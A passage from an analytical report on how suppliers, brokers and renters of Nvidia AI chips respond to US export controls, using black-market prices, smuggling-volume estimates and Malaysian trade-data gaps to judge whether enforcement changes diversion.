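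A supplier can also stop selling to a distributor it suspects of diversion. Bloomberg traced 22 Dell servers containing restricted H800 chips from Aperia, a Singapore company that was an official Nvidia partner, to a company in Shanghai, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's banned H800, H100 and H200 chips found at Shanghai AI facility*. Dell said it ended all sales and support to Aperia in February 2025 because of concerns about diversion. Singapore arrested Aperia's chief executive that month on charges of defrauding server suppliers, so it is unclear whether Dell acted on its own checks or on news of the arrest. He has pleaded not guilty, and Aperia denies wrongdoing.

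Stricter screening can turn into over-compliance, where sellers refuse lawful business to avoid the risk of a penalty. Suppose a seller would make a profit of $1 million on a $10 million order and could face a $20 million fine if the buyer diverted it. The order is worth taking only if the chance of being fined is below 1/21, or about 5 per cent. If the seller thinks the authorities would fine it for half of its customers' diversions, it will refuse any buyer that seems more than about 10 per cent likely to divert, even though nine out of ten buyers at that threshold would be honest.

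When enforcement is inconsistent, a seller that can't tell which rules the government will apply may assume the strictest ones. Honest companies then turn away lawful buyers, who may go to less careful sellers, while dishonest companies take advantage of the inconsistency.

Operators and suppliers reacted quickly to the November 2026 rule. In The Business Times' *‘Chilling effect’*, Serene Nah of the data-centre company Digital Realty said it would need to be "more selective" about customers at its new Singapore site and might favour those that could import chips more easily. Another operator, Keppel, expected little impact. Nvidia reportedly stopped shipping servers to the four Southeast Asian countries where licences are now required, according to *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026). If the halt covers American-owned data centres, which the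 rule exempts, it goes further than the law requires.

Some companies held back even before the rule appeared. CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions* quotes Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies in Singapore, as saying that data-centre deals in Malaysia were already on hold because lenders would not commit money without knowing when the chips would arrive. An analyst cited in NextShark's *U.S. limits AI chip sales to four Southeast Asian countries* said an earlier US chip rule had delayed project awards by six to seven months. Unpredictable policy caused these delays for lawful businesses, but they are weak evidence of how smugglers respond, because smugglers don't usually need bank financing for a data centre.

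### Sellers that avoid asking

It can be hard for outsiders to tell whether a seller was deceived by a buyer or preferred not to know. In October 2024 Hao Global, the company of the Texas defendant Hsu, bought 60 H100 baseboards, circuit boards that each connect up to eight chips, from Lenovo for $10.8 million. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance team that the final user was in the United States, The Wire China reports, but the real buyer was in Shenzhen. A courier collected the chips in North Carolina, and they went through New York and Singapore to Hong Kong. This does not show that Lenovo suspected anything, but a check that relies on the buyer's word will miss buyers who lie carefully.

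Larger orders may attract closer checks. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, describes a broker calling himself William whose $120 million order was large enough to require an on-site inspection by Nvidia staff. Epoch AI still counts the order's 2,400 chips among alleged diversions. A size threshold also gives brokers a reason to split large orders.

A seller who asks loses the sale whenever the buyer turns out to be a front. In the example above, the seller would give up a certain $1 million to avoid a possible $20 million fine, which makes sense only if the chance of being punished for not asking is above about 5 per cent. Below that, not asking is more profitable, however many of the seller's customers are fronts. Reputational damage or a denial order would lower the threshold.

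This group therefore cares less about how many smugglers go to prison than about whether the authorities pursue suppliers that ignored warning signs. Judging by the public record, they have little to fear. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro over its co-founder's alleged scheme, and the large fines on Applied Materials and Cadence were for those companies' own exports, not for failing to notice what a customer did.

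Nvidia defended the Bangkok orders in the Super Micro case by arguing that a young company's growth plan is not a warning sign. Its spokesperson added that American companies follow the laws as they are, "not as America's critics wish they were", according to Engadget. This is reasonable as a matter of fairness, since a supplier can only follow duties it can identify. But BIS's guidance of May 2025 named a lack of data-centre capacity as a sign of possible diversion, so the argument is weaker for orders after that date. The shipments that the indictment describes in most detail ended that same month, so the guidance came too late for most of them.

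Daniel Remler, a former head of AI policy at the State Department, told Bloomberg he had never received a straight answer about how so many chips could be going to Southeast Asia if they were not serving customers in China. A supplier could have answered without admitting to any diversion, because renting computing power to most Chinese companies was then widely regarded as lawful.

### Companies that divert knowingly

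Messages in court records show that some alleged smugglers considered the risk of getting caught. In March 2024, Matthew Kelly allegedly sent his partner Stanley Yi Zheng a draft pitch for partners in a "lucrative" trade in Nvidia chips for China. Zheng replied that Kelly had to remove every reference to China because it would attract the US government's attention, Gerut reports. When Kelly said that other people already had the details, Zheng assured him that talk alone couldn't be used as evidence against them.

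The pitch came five months after a supplier's compliance controls blocked the group's $170 million order. If the allegations are true, the group kept trying after that failure and became more secretive because they knew about enforcement. They also badly misjudged their chances, since prosecutors are now using the messages as evidence. Greg Thomas, who runs a company that monitors the grey market in chips, told Gerut that smugglers persist because "the money is just too good".

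New firms can enter the trade easily, so banning one does little to prevent evasion. ALX Solutions, the California company formed 20 days after the licence requirement began, allegedly shipped chips for almost three years. It also failed a BIS end-use check in Singapore, according to Morrison Foerster. The Florida defendants allegedly ordered chips through Janford Realtor, a company with no legitimate role in the industry.

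Losing a shipment may not end a scheme. Malaysian customs seized 72 servers in June 2026 and another 30, worth about $12 million, on 15 October. Officials linked the October shipment to a suspected syndicate behind five attempted operations, including the one in June, according to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*. If they are right, the group kept going after losing about $29 million in June, assuming those servers were worth roughly as much each as the October ones.

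### Evidence that diversion moves to other routes

To show displacement, a researcher would need to see diversion fall on one route after it became riskier and rise on another. The evidence so far mostly shows several routes in use at the same time.

C4ADS (2026), a US investigative non-profit, searched Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records. It identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Some chips went from Taiwan to Vietnam and then to Hong Kong. Vietnam's chip-testing facilities are a plausible reason to send chips there.

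Profit New Limited in Hong Kong accounted for $8.7 million, about 65 per cent of the total, on a single day in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. One trader could therefore create or hide an apparent shift between countries or years. Tom's Hardware suggests that the company was preparing for tighter controls in April 2025, but those controls mainly affected the H20, while C4ADS was tracking chips that the United States had already restricted.

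C4ADS says its figures almost certainly understate the trade because it counted only chips explicitly mentioned in the records. Smugglers often leave chips out of the paperwork. The Malaysian servers seized in October had allegedly been declared as electronic components, and Hsu's network allegedly relabelled chips as adapters. Investigators who rely on trade records are therefore most likely to find people who saw no need to hide the goods, and the $13.4 million is far less than the $510 million of servers in the Super Micro indictment. Some of the high-value records also lacked figures for freight, insurance or weight, so they may be inaccurate.

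All Eyes on Wagner's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025) used trade data to identify six shipments of A100 and H100 chips worth $642,060. On the Vietnamese route, the exporter and the Chinese recipient were both called Etron, so they may be related. The study supports C4ADS's finding that traders used Vietnam and Malaysia, although some of the same shipments may appear in both. The evidence for India is weaker because officials have not confirmed any comparable smuggling case there.

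C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth about $1.7 million, between 1 July 2025 and 15 January 2026. The chips were often buried in large contracts with many products, and small regional resellers without established licences to sell Nvidia products often handled the sales. A state-owned telecoms institute, for example, bought four A100s from a supplier that was not an authorised Nvidia distributor. Some of C4ADS's other examples are less direct, including a tender that had not yet been awarded and one that concerns networking equipment instead of AI chips.

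A purchase record also doesn't show when or how a chip entered China. In 2024, Reuters found that 10 Chinese institutions had bought servers with restricted chips, but it could not tell whether the sellers were using old stock. Nvidia said the products had been widely available before the restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *China acquired recently banned Nvidia chips in Super Micro and Dell servers*. Old stock could also explain purchases of the A100, which the United States restricted in October 2022.

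Northwestern Polytechnical University, which has been on the Entity List since 2001, bought two H200s in October 2026 for about $123,000, according to Financial Express' *China military-linked university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist*. These chips could not have been old stock from before the controls, because Nvidia released the H200 after they began. But the record does not show where the university's supplier obtained the chips or whether anyone broke US law.

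The clearest example of an intermediary acting to avoid scrutiny comes from a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives*. A Chinese AI company was renting servers in a Malaysian data centre through a subsidiary registered in Singapore. As Singapore tightened its scrutiny of AI technology exports, the data-centre company asked its client to register in Malaysia instead, and the servers stayed in the same data centre.

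In the earlier example of two hubs, brokers would switch countries unless doing so cost them more than $2.5 million an order. Registering a new subsidiary costs far less, so even a small difference in scrutiny could justify it. But the rental is only one case, and it was apparently lawful at the time. The business was avoiding attention rather than changing smuggling routes, and it was responding more to Singapore's enforcement than to Washington's.

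### Renting instead of smuggling

The same Chinese company had found a way to use advanced chips without importing them. Four of its engineers flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur, each carrying 15 hard drives that held 80 terabytes of data each, 4,800 terabytes in total. Sending the data over the internet would have been slow and might have attracted attention. The engineers used the data to train an AI model on 300 rented Nvidia servers.

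Other companies rented chips openly. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, gained access to about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to 3DTested's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*. The chief executive of Indosat, its Indonesian partner, said that Indosat treated all foreign clients the same once they had met the regulations and that INF never had physical access to the chips, according to Fudzilla's *China taps Nvidia kit through a maze of middlemen*. Indosat could earn money from Chinese demand without taking a smuggler's risks.

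For the customer, renting spreads the cost over time and leaves maintenance to the operator, while buyers of diverted systems find that Nvidia refuses to service them. Renting also keeps American hardware out of the customer's accounts. Many Chinese technology companies avoid owning Nvidia servers directly for fear of US sanctions, industry sources told Reuters, as reported in The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for restricted companies.

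While renting chips abroad was easy, few customers who could rent had reason to pay a smuggler much more than the cost and inconvenience of renting. Smugglers kept the customers who could not or would not rent, such as those a foreign operator would refuse or those unwilling to send sensitive data abroad. Blocking diversion but leaving remote access open would therefore push some demand towards renting, while restricting both would leave more customers willing to pay smugglers.

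Under the November 2026 rule, data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China must obtain licences by mid-February 2027 to continue, or risk losing access to future exports. People in the trade told CNBC that by 25 November, nine days after the announcement, sellers were offering thousands of B300 chips that had been meant for data centres serving Chinese customers. Stan reports that Jack Duhamel, president of the marketplace GPU Mart, said one seller had given the rule as its reason for selling. Asian data centres were also looking for American tenants, and rental prices had dipped.

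This is unusually direct evidence that intermediaries change their plans when the rules change. It does not show where the surplus chips will go. An American data centre may buy them, but a buyer in China might offer several times as much.

### What resale prices reveal about risk

Black-market prices indirectly measure the risk that smugglers see. By the formula used earlier, a broker that expects a 10 per cent chance of losing its profit plus twice the value of the order needs a markup of about 22 per cent to break even.

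Epoch AI's study includes both purchase and resale prices for two reported deals. In one, about 2,000 chips bought for roughly $50 million resold for $103 million, a markup of 106 per cent. In the other, 4,800 chips bought for $180 million resold for $230 million, a markup of 28 per cent. A solvent broker who cared only about expected profit would accept the first deal if the chance of punishment were below about 35 per cent, and the second only if it were below 12 per cent.

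Both deals work out at roughly $50,000 a chip on resale. The markups differ mainly because the first set of chips cost about $25,000 each and the second about $37,500, so the threefold difference is not evidence that the first broker saw three times as much risk. The second broker may have bought later in the chain, after someone else had taken a profit. A markup also has to cover transport, false paperwork and any other middlemen, so these percentages are upper limits on the risk that a solvent broker would accept, not estimates of what it expected.

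Prices for servers with eight B300 chips have risen much faster in China than in the United States.

| Date | Price in China | Price in the United States | Markup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan (about $570,000) | $500,000 | 14% |
| April 2026 | 7 million yuan (about $1 million) | $550,000 | 82% |
| September 2026 | $2 million | $500,000–600,000 | 230–300% |
| November 2026 | $3 million–3.4 million | $500,000–600,000 | 400–580% |

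The first two rows come from The Standard. The last two come from a Washington Post investigation in Shenzhen, summarised in The Insider's *В Китае открыто продают запрещенные к экспорту в Китай чипы Nvidia*. These two rows use a November estimate of the American price. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) puts the latest Chinese price at five to six times the American one.

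Four industry sources told Reuters that B300 prices rose sharply after the March 2026 prosecution of Super Micro's co-founder, as a crackdown on smuggling reduced supply. This is the best available evidence that a prosecution affected the trade. But the sources also cited strong demand for computing, and uncertainty over H200 exports also raised prices. The Financial Times attributed higher prices to both the American crackdown and a Chinese customs freeze on legally approved chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*.

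Scarcity can raise the markup on smuggled servers even if brokers think the risk is unchanged. If supply falls from 1,000 servers a month to 500, buyers will bid up the price until they want only 500. In time, high profits should attract new smugglers and bring the price back down towards their costs, including the cost of risk. But new smugglers first have to find someone who will sell them servers.

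The price of older machines supports this explanation. Servers with five-year-old A100 chips roughly tripled in price, to as much as 600,000 yuan ($82,000). China had bought many A100s before the United States restricted them, and reselling them inside the country breaks no Chinese law. A shortage would make those machines more expensive, but a higher risk of punishment for smugglers would not do so by itself.

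A low markup is therefore more informative than a high one. At a markup of 14 per cent, a solvent broker would have to think its chance of punishment was below about 7 per cent for smuggling to be worthwhile. This suggests that at least some smugglers felt fairly safe in late 2025, when Commerce was not enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule and was adding no companies to the Entity List. However, the 14 per cent figure is based on anonymous price estimates. Brokers using shell companies might also have accepted a low markup while expecting to be caught more often, because they had less to lose.

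Rising prices also weaken deterrence for the remaining smugglers. If the fine is twice the American price, smuggling breaks even at a 29 per cent chance of punishment when the markup is 82 per cent, and at a 67 per cent chance when the markup is 400 per cent. A crackdown that removes one large smuggler therefore increases the reward for replacing it, though it may still reduce the number of chips smuggled. A Shenzhen trader named Wu told the Washington Post that restrictions raise prices, but that beyond a certain point demand becomes very low, which is bad for business.

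### Evidence on waivers and stalled cases

Most of the direct evidence concerns stricter rules or enforcement, and very little concerns gaps. In the published interviews and court messages, no distributor says it began diverting chips because of the waiver of the AI Diffusion Rule, the pause in Entity List additions or the slow progress of the Megaspeed case. There also appears to be no survey of distributors on the subject.

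The closest evidence comes from companies that try to comply. Dechert's advice on the Affiliates Rule implied that some clients had delayed preparing for it while it was suspended. Morrison Foerster, however, told clients in early 2026 that easing some restrictions was unlikely to change the government's focus on enforcement, and that licensing some exports would increase the pressure to stop illicit ones. Companies with good lawyers may therefore have seen a smaller enforcement gap than the headlines suggested.

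Brokers who knowingly divert chips are less likely to get such advice, and they rarely explain themselves unless they are caught. Prosecutors also choose which messages go into court records, and they pick those that prove a defendant knew the sale was illegal. Messages about why the defendant thought a particular month was a good time to ship would matter much less to their case, so the absence of such messages from the public record is only weak evidence that brokers ignored the waivers.

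## Whether smuggling volumes rise and fall with enforcement

If lax or erratic enforcement encourages diversion, more chips should reach China after a waiver and fewer after a crackdown. Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers estimate them from indictments, press investigations and sellers' advertisements. These estimates give a fair idea of the trade's size but are poor evidence of why it grows or shrinks.

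In the most detailed estimate, from April 2026, Epoch AI put the total smuggled into China through the end of 2025 at a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 on 8-bit numbers, so a newer B200 counts as about 2.5 and an older A100 as about 0.3. The median would be roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China, and the top of the range would be more than half.

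### Counting from both ends of the trade

Epoch AI estimated total chip smuggling into China in two ways, one based on chips diverted from the lawful supply chain and the other on sales to buyers in China, and combined the results.

The diversion estimate starts from public allegations that about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, were diverted in 2024 and 2025. The Super Micro case and the chips apparently missing from Megaspeed's data centres make up 89 per cent of that total. The model lowers the figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. For example, it uses a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion for the servers diverted by the Super Micro defendants, and a range of zero to 50,000 for the missing Megaspeed chips that went to China. It then raises the figure on the assumption that journalists and the authorities have detected only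 about 25 per cent of all diversion.

A rough calculation that counts the two large cases at their midpoints and the rest in full gives about 191,000 H100-equivalents. The model treats reports as about 80 per cent accurate, which reduces the figure to 153,000. Dividing by the exact median detection rate, 24.5 per cent, gives about 620,000. Epoch AI's own median for this method is 530,000, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Both come from a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with random values for each uncertain input.

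The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, it assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The geometric midpoints of those ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips, which gives a total of 118,000 chips. Because some buyers arrange their own imports, the model assumes that these sellers handle about 82 per cent of smuggled chips, which would raise the total to 144,000. Over both years, this method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

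The two medians are close, but the top of each range is about ten times the bottom, so the ranges could easily have overlapped even if one method were badly wrong.

### Where the 25 per cent detection rate comes from

Epoch AI based its detection rate on those for other kinds of wrongdoing, citing 25 per cent for tax evasion and 33 per cent for corporate fraud. It considers financial fraud a better comparison than drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender can expose earlier shipments that nobody noticed at the time.

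The share of chip smuggling that is detected could be lower or higher than this comparison suggests. It could be lower because BIS usually had no licence application to check for a sale to Malaysia or Thailand, whereas tax inspectors have returns and large companies have auditors. But billions of dollars' worth of servers are hard to hide, and schemes of that size may account for most of the trade. If so, investigators may already have found a large share of it.

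The assumed detection rate produces most of the spread in the diversion estimate. With a rate of 10 per cent, the 153,000 in the rough calculation becomes 1.5 million, and with 60 per cent it becomes 255,000. The report's main text gives a range of 10 to 80 per cent for the rate, while a footnote gives 10 to 60 per cent.

The rate is the share of smuggled computing power that had come to public attention by early 2026. Although it matches the 25 per cent chance of detection in the earlier break-even example, it should not be used there, because exposure often brings no penalty. Megaspeed, for instance, has faced no charges. The rate also gives most weight to the biggest schemes, and a broker who diverts a few servers at a time may be much less likely to be caught than someone who diverts thousands.

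Assuming a fixed detection rate also makes the estimates unsuitable for judging enforcement. If better enforcement cut smuggling from 100,000 chips a year to 75,000 and doubled detection from 20 to 40 per cent, known smuggling would rise from 20,000 chips to 30,000. A researcher who assumed a 25 per cent detection rate in both years would conclude that smuggling had grown from 80,000 chips to 120,000, although it had fallen by a quarter.

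In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, the newsletter ChinaTalk describes a simulation that at first estimated that smugglers moved 240,000 H100-equivalents into China in 2025. The investigation that led to the Super Micro indictment raised the median estimate by 30 per cent, to 312,000, although the smuggling itself was long over.

A newer allegation could raise the totals again. In November 2026 The Information alleged that a network linked to Megaspeed had helped move about 240,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China. Reuters could not verify this, according to Outlook India. The alleged number is nearly five times Epoch AI's upper estimate for Megaspeed. It is also hard to reconcile with Nvidia's inspections, which found the equivalent of about 86,000 of the at least 136,000 processors Megaspeed had imported by November 2025, although the network reportedly included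 other companies.

Contracts are an even less reliable measure of smuggling volumes. Reuters found $13.3 billion in Megaspeed contracts, orders, advances and financing agreements from 2024 and 2025, almost three times the $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware the company had imported. Mediafax's *Afaceri de 13,3 miliarde de dolari cu tehnologie Nvidia* notes that the documents do not show that anyone shipped the equipment illegally to China, or that Chinese companies used it remotely.

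### Chip counts and computing power

An earlier estimate comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It puts the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at about 140,000, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. In 2023, Grunewald and Fist had given even odds that a concerted effort would smuggle more than 12,500 chips in 2024.

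Their model has two routes. In the main one, small sellers buy through shell companies. Epoch AI later adopted the model's assumptions about these sellers. In the second route, between one and ten cloud companies each buy 10,000 to 100,000 chips and divert at least 40 per cent of them. The model gives it only a 20 per cent chance of having operated alongside the first in 2024.

The estimate depends heavily on a few large dealers. News reports suggested that sellers averaged about 200 chips a year, which Grunewald and Fist used as the bottom of their range. With 75 sellers, that would be 15,000 chips a year. Their estimate was much higher because reporters had also found single deals of up to 4,800 chips. A search of three Chinese websites found 132 listings that implied a stock of about 100,000 chips, although some of the listings may have been fake.

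The table compares the three estimates. Epoch AI converted the CNAS figure to H100-equivalents, and the result is lower than the chip count because about a third of those chips were probably A100s.

| Median estimate | Chips, 2024 | H100-equivalents, 2024 | Chips, 2025 | H100-equivalents, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | about 140,000 | 103,000 | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | 140,000 | 216,000 | 312,000 |
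| Epoch AI | 169,000 | 159,000 | 280,000 | 480,000 |

ChinaTalk took the CNAS figure for 2024 and counted each chip as one H100, which gave it a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents for the two years. Using the lower conversion would reduce that to about 415,000. The broad agreement among the three estimates is only weak evidence that they are right, because they share sources and methods. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, Epoch AI reused much of the CNAS method, and both of these later estimates rely on the Super Micro indictment.

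### Why smuggling appeared to triple in 2025

Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled computing power rose from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. The number of smuggled chips rose by only about two-thirds, from 169,000 to 280,000. The rest of the increase came from better chips, as B200s and B300s replaced older models and raised the average smuggled chip's power from 0.94 H100s to 1.7. Commerce stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, but the threefold rise in computing power overstates any effect this had on the number of chips smuggled.

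There were also far more chips to smuggle. The computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If smugglers had kept the same share of the market, the 159,000 would have become about 400,000. The estimate for 2025 is a fifth higher, a small difference given its 90 per cent range of 189,000 to 1.29 million. Going by the medians, smuggling grew little faster than the market, so there is little extra growth for the waiver, the H20 ban or anything else to explain.

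The waiver may still have done harm. Without it, large shipments to Southeast Asia would have needed a licence, and smuggling might not have kept pace with the growth in supply. Annual figures cannot show whether this would have happened.

The quarterly figures are no better evidence of whether smuggling responds to enforcement. For 2024, Epoch AI divided its annual total according to how many H100s Nvidia had produced one quarter earlier, which gave the first quarter 18 per cent and the last 33 per cent. For 2025, it split the year into the periods before, during and after the H20 ban, and raised the upper bound for a single seller from 12,000 chips a year to 40,000 during the ban. A chart of these figures would show smuggling rising with production in 2024 and with the ban in 2025 because the model assumes both.

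### Sales during the H20 ban

Sales were assumed to be higher during the ban because a Financial Times investigation published in July 2025 found that more than $1 billion of Nvidia chips, including B200s, had reached China in the three months after Washington tightened its controls. The newspaper relied on sales contracts, company documents and people with direct knowledge of the deals, according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*. Export Compliance Daily's *$1 Billion of Advanced Nvidia Chips Smuggled to China Earlier This Year* (2025) reports that several Chinese distributors began selling B200s to data-centre suppliers in May. One seller, Gate of the Era, reportedly accounted for almost $400 million.

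The ban could plausibly have increased smuggling because it cut off a large supply of chips. Chinese companies had bought nearly $18 billion of H20s from 2024 until sales stopped in April, equal to about 220,000 H100s in computing power. Over roughly five quarters, that averages about 44,000 H100-equivalents a quarter. By Epoch AI's conversion, the $1 billion of smuggled chips also came to about 44,000 H100-equivalents. Smuggling was therefore large enough to replace the lost H20s, at least in raw computing power, though the close match between the two figures is a coincidence.

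The Financial Times finding does not show that smuggling increased, because nobody collected comparable contracts for the previous three months. The annual median for 2025 is equivalent to 120,000 H100-equivalents a quarter, and $1 billion of chips is little more than a third of that. The newspaper may have found part of a surge or part of the existing trade.

Too much else happened in the same three months. Nvidia had only recently begun shipping B200s in large numbers, so distributors could hardly have sold many before the spring. The waiver of the AI Diffusion Rule and the $510 million of alleged Super Micro shipments also fell within this period. Some of those shipments may have contained the same machines that the Financial Times traced.

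Events after July give slightly better evidence that buyers switched between legal and smuggled chips. Epoch AI notes that the US decision to allow H20 sales again seemed at first to reduce grey-market demand. China then restricted H20 imports, and it is unclear whether smuggling recovered. Even a clear rise and fall in smuggling would mainly show how smugglers respond to a stricter rule, because the US ban changed what was legal, not how consistently the government enforced its rules.

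### The $3.2 billion gap in Malaysian trade records

Customs data can reveal smuggling even when no one is caught. Mirror statistics compare what one country records as exports with what its partner records as imports. A smuggler in Malaysia has good reason to lie to Malaysian customs about a server, but much less reason to lie to Chinese customs, because selling these chips inside China is legal. The Chinese record may therefore be accurate even when the Malaysian one is false.

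In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI describes the $3.2 billion gap as consistent with smuggling. If the whole gap were servers like those in the Super Micro case, it would amount to about 180,000 H100-equivalents, or 27 per cent of the estimated total.

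False declarations like those on the servers that Malaysian customs seized in 2026 could create such a gap. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* puts all the seizures linked to the suspected syndicate at just over $25 million. Officials valued the 72 servers from June 2026 at about $13 million, so the earlier estimate of $29 million, which assumed the October price per server, was too high. The seizures came after the period that the trade data cover, and they amount to less than 1 per cent of the gap.

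The gap could also have innocent causes. China records imports mainly by the country where the goods were made, while exporters usually record the last destination they know of. AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) notes that trade statistics treat Hong Kong and mainland China as separate. If a factory in Johor sends a server to Hong Kong and a trader there sends it on to Shenzhen, Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong and China records an import from Malaysia.

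Malaysia makes many servers that could be shipped this way. According to TrendForce (2025), the Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn began mass-producing server racks in Johor in 2023, and in late 2024 Super Micro began shipping from new capacity there of up to 5,000 racks a month. Many servers contain no restricted chips, and servers with H20s were legal to sell to China until April 2025. If Johor's factories had put less than a fifth of the H20s that China bought into servers and shipped them through Hong Kong, those servers could account for the whole gap.

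Other explanations matter less. Import values usually include freight and insurance, but these normally add only a few per cent, and China's figure is more than six times Malaysia's. Shipments that leave in December and arrive in January make little difference over two years. The two countries might also classify the same machine differently, one as a server and the other as parts, which could make a large difference if the goods were valuable enough.

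The rule on origin can also hide smuggling. If a Malaysian broker diverts a Taiwanese-made server to China, it should appear in China's records as an import from Taiwan. The Malaysian gap could therefore include lawful trade and still miss much of the diversion through Malaysia. The first things to check are Malaysia's server exports to Hong Kong and the prices in China's server import records, since a server with eight B200s costs far more than an ordinary one.

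### A better test

A change in the gap would be more informative than its size. If causes other than smuggling stay about the same from month to month, a sudden fall in the gap after a prosecution is more likely to reflect a fall in smuggling. Both countries publish monthly trade figures, so researchers could measure how the gap changed after an event with a known date, and compare that with the change on routes the event did not affect.

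Suppose US prosecutors charge a network in Thailand, and the gap between Thai and Chinese records then falls from $200 million a month to $120 million, while the gap for Vietnam falls from $100 million to $90 million. Vietnam's decline suggests that Thailand's gap would have fallen by $10 million without the charges, so the estimated effect of the charges is the remaining $70 million a month. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

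Displacement can make this calculation badly misleading. If the Thai smugglers moved to Vietnam and the gap there rose to $160 million, the calculation would attribute a fall of $140 million a month to the prosecution, even though the total had fallen by only $20 million. Researchers would need to add up the gaps across all plausible routes, or use as a comparison a kind of trade that smugglers cannot switch to, such as trade in ordinary servers.

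Prices in China would help separate enforcement from demand.

| | Fewer chips smuggled | More chips smuggled |
|---|---|---|
| Price in China rises | Stricter enforcement | Stronger Chinese demand |
| Price in China falls | Weaker demand, perhaps because licensed chips have arrived | Laxer enforcement, or more chips available to divert |

The May 2025 waiver is a poor event to study because too much else happened that spring, including a rush to buy before the AI Diffusion Rule took effect. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up 366 per cent on a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. Measured against that month, trade would appear to fall after the waiver. Malaysia's later permit rule is also difficult to use because it gave smugglers another reason to mislabel their exports, which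 would widen the gap even if they shipped fewer servers.

The Super Micro indictment of March 2026 is a more promising event for this test, and the B300 server prices given earlier allow a crude version of it. Between late 2025 and April 2026, those prices rose by 75 per cent in China and by 10 per cent in the United States. A worldwide shortage cannot explain most of that difference. But The Standard reports that Chinese prices had been climbing since early in the year, before the indictment. Demand in China was also surging. Three leading Chinese AI developers reported that use of their models had risen as much as six- or sevenfold since December.

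Smaller products became more expensive too. *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*, by Thubron, cites Financial Times figures showing that the price of the RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation card, rose from about 50,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to as much as 130,000. That was a larger percentage increase than for B300 servers, whose price had roughly doubled. Buyers who could no longer get servers may have bought the cards instead, or a general rise in demand may have raised all chip prices. Monthly import figures could help show which happened, since a crackdown should have reduced server imports and a surge in demand should have increased them.

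Earlier prices also complicate the case against the waivers. Grunewald and Fist found that smuggled chips in 2024 generally cost little more than chips bought legally in the United States and arrived within weeks. At least one large deal that year had a much higher markup. But if low markups mean that smugglers felt safe in late 2025, many of them seem to have felt about as safe before any of the waivers.

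The remote-access rule of November 2026 gives a second comparison. In the weeks after Washington announced it, the price of renting a B300 rose by almost 10 per cent in China. In the United States it fell by about 7 per cent, from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19 (方, 2026, *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元*). The gap of about 17 percentage points fits the prediction that customers who lose access to data centres abroad will compete for chips inside China. But the rule may also have pushed down the American price, because Asian data centres that lost Chinese customers were looking for American ones. The gap would then overstate the rule's effect on the Chinese price. Neither price shows whether more servers are now being smuggled.

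## How host governments change the risk of diversion

Trade records and black-market prices can suggest that servers are being diverted from Malaysia or Thailand, but proving it requires opening crates, obtaining bank statements and questioning the broker. Abroad, BIS agents need the host government's consent to inspect a warehouse, and its police and courts to seize documents or detain a suspect. A broker's chance of punishment, p in the earlier calculation, therefore depends partly on officials who have no duty to enforce American law. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said on 24 November 2026, "We do not enforce America's export controls," according to The Straits Times' *S'pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*. He added that Singapore did not want companies to use it to get around those controls.

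### What a host gains and loses by helping

Malaysia has the most at stake. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2 per cent of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, or RM123.5 billion (about $30 billion), according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* reports industry estimates that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market. Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Test Thailand’s Data Centre Pipeline and Regional Lenders* (2026) puts the China-linked share for Southeast Asia as a whole at 32 to 63 per cent. The width of that range suggests that nobody has good records.

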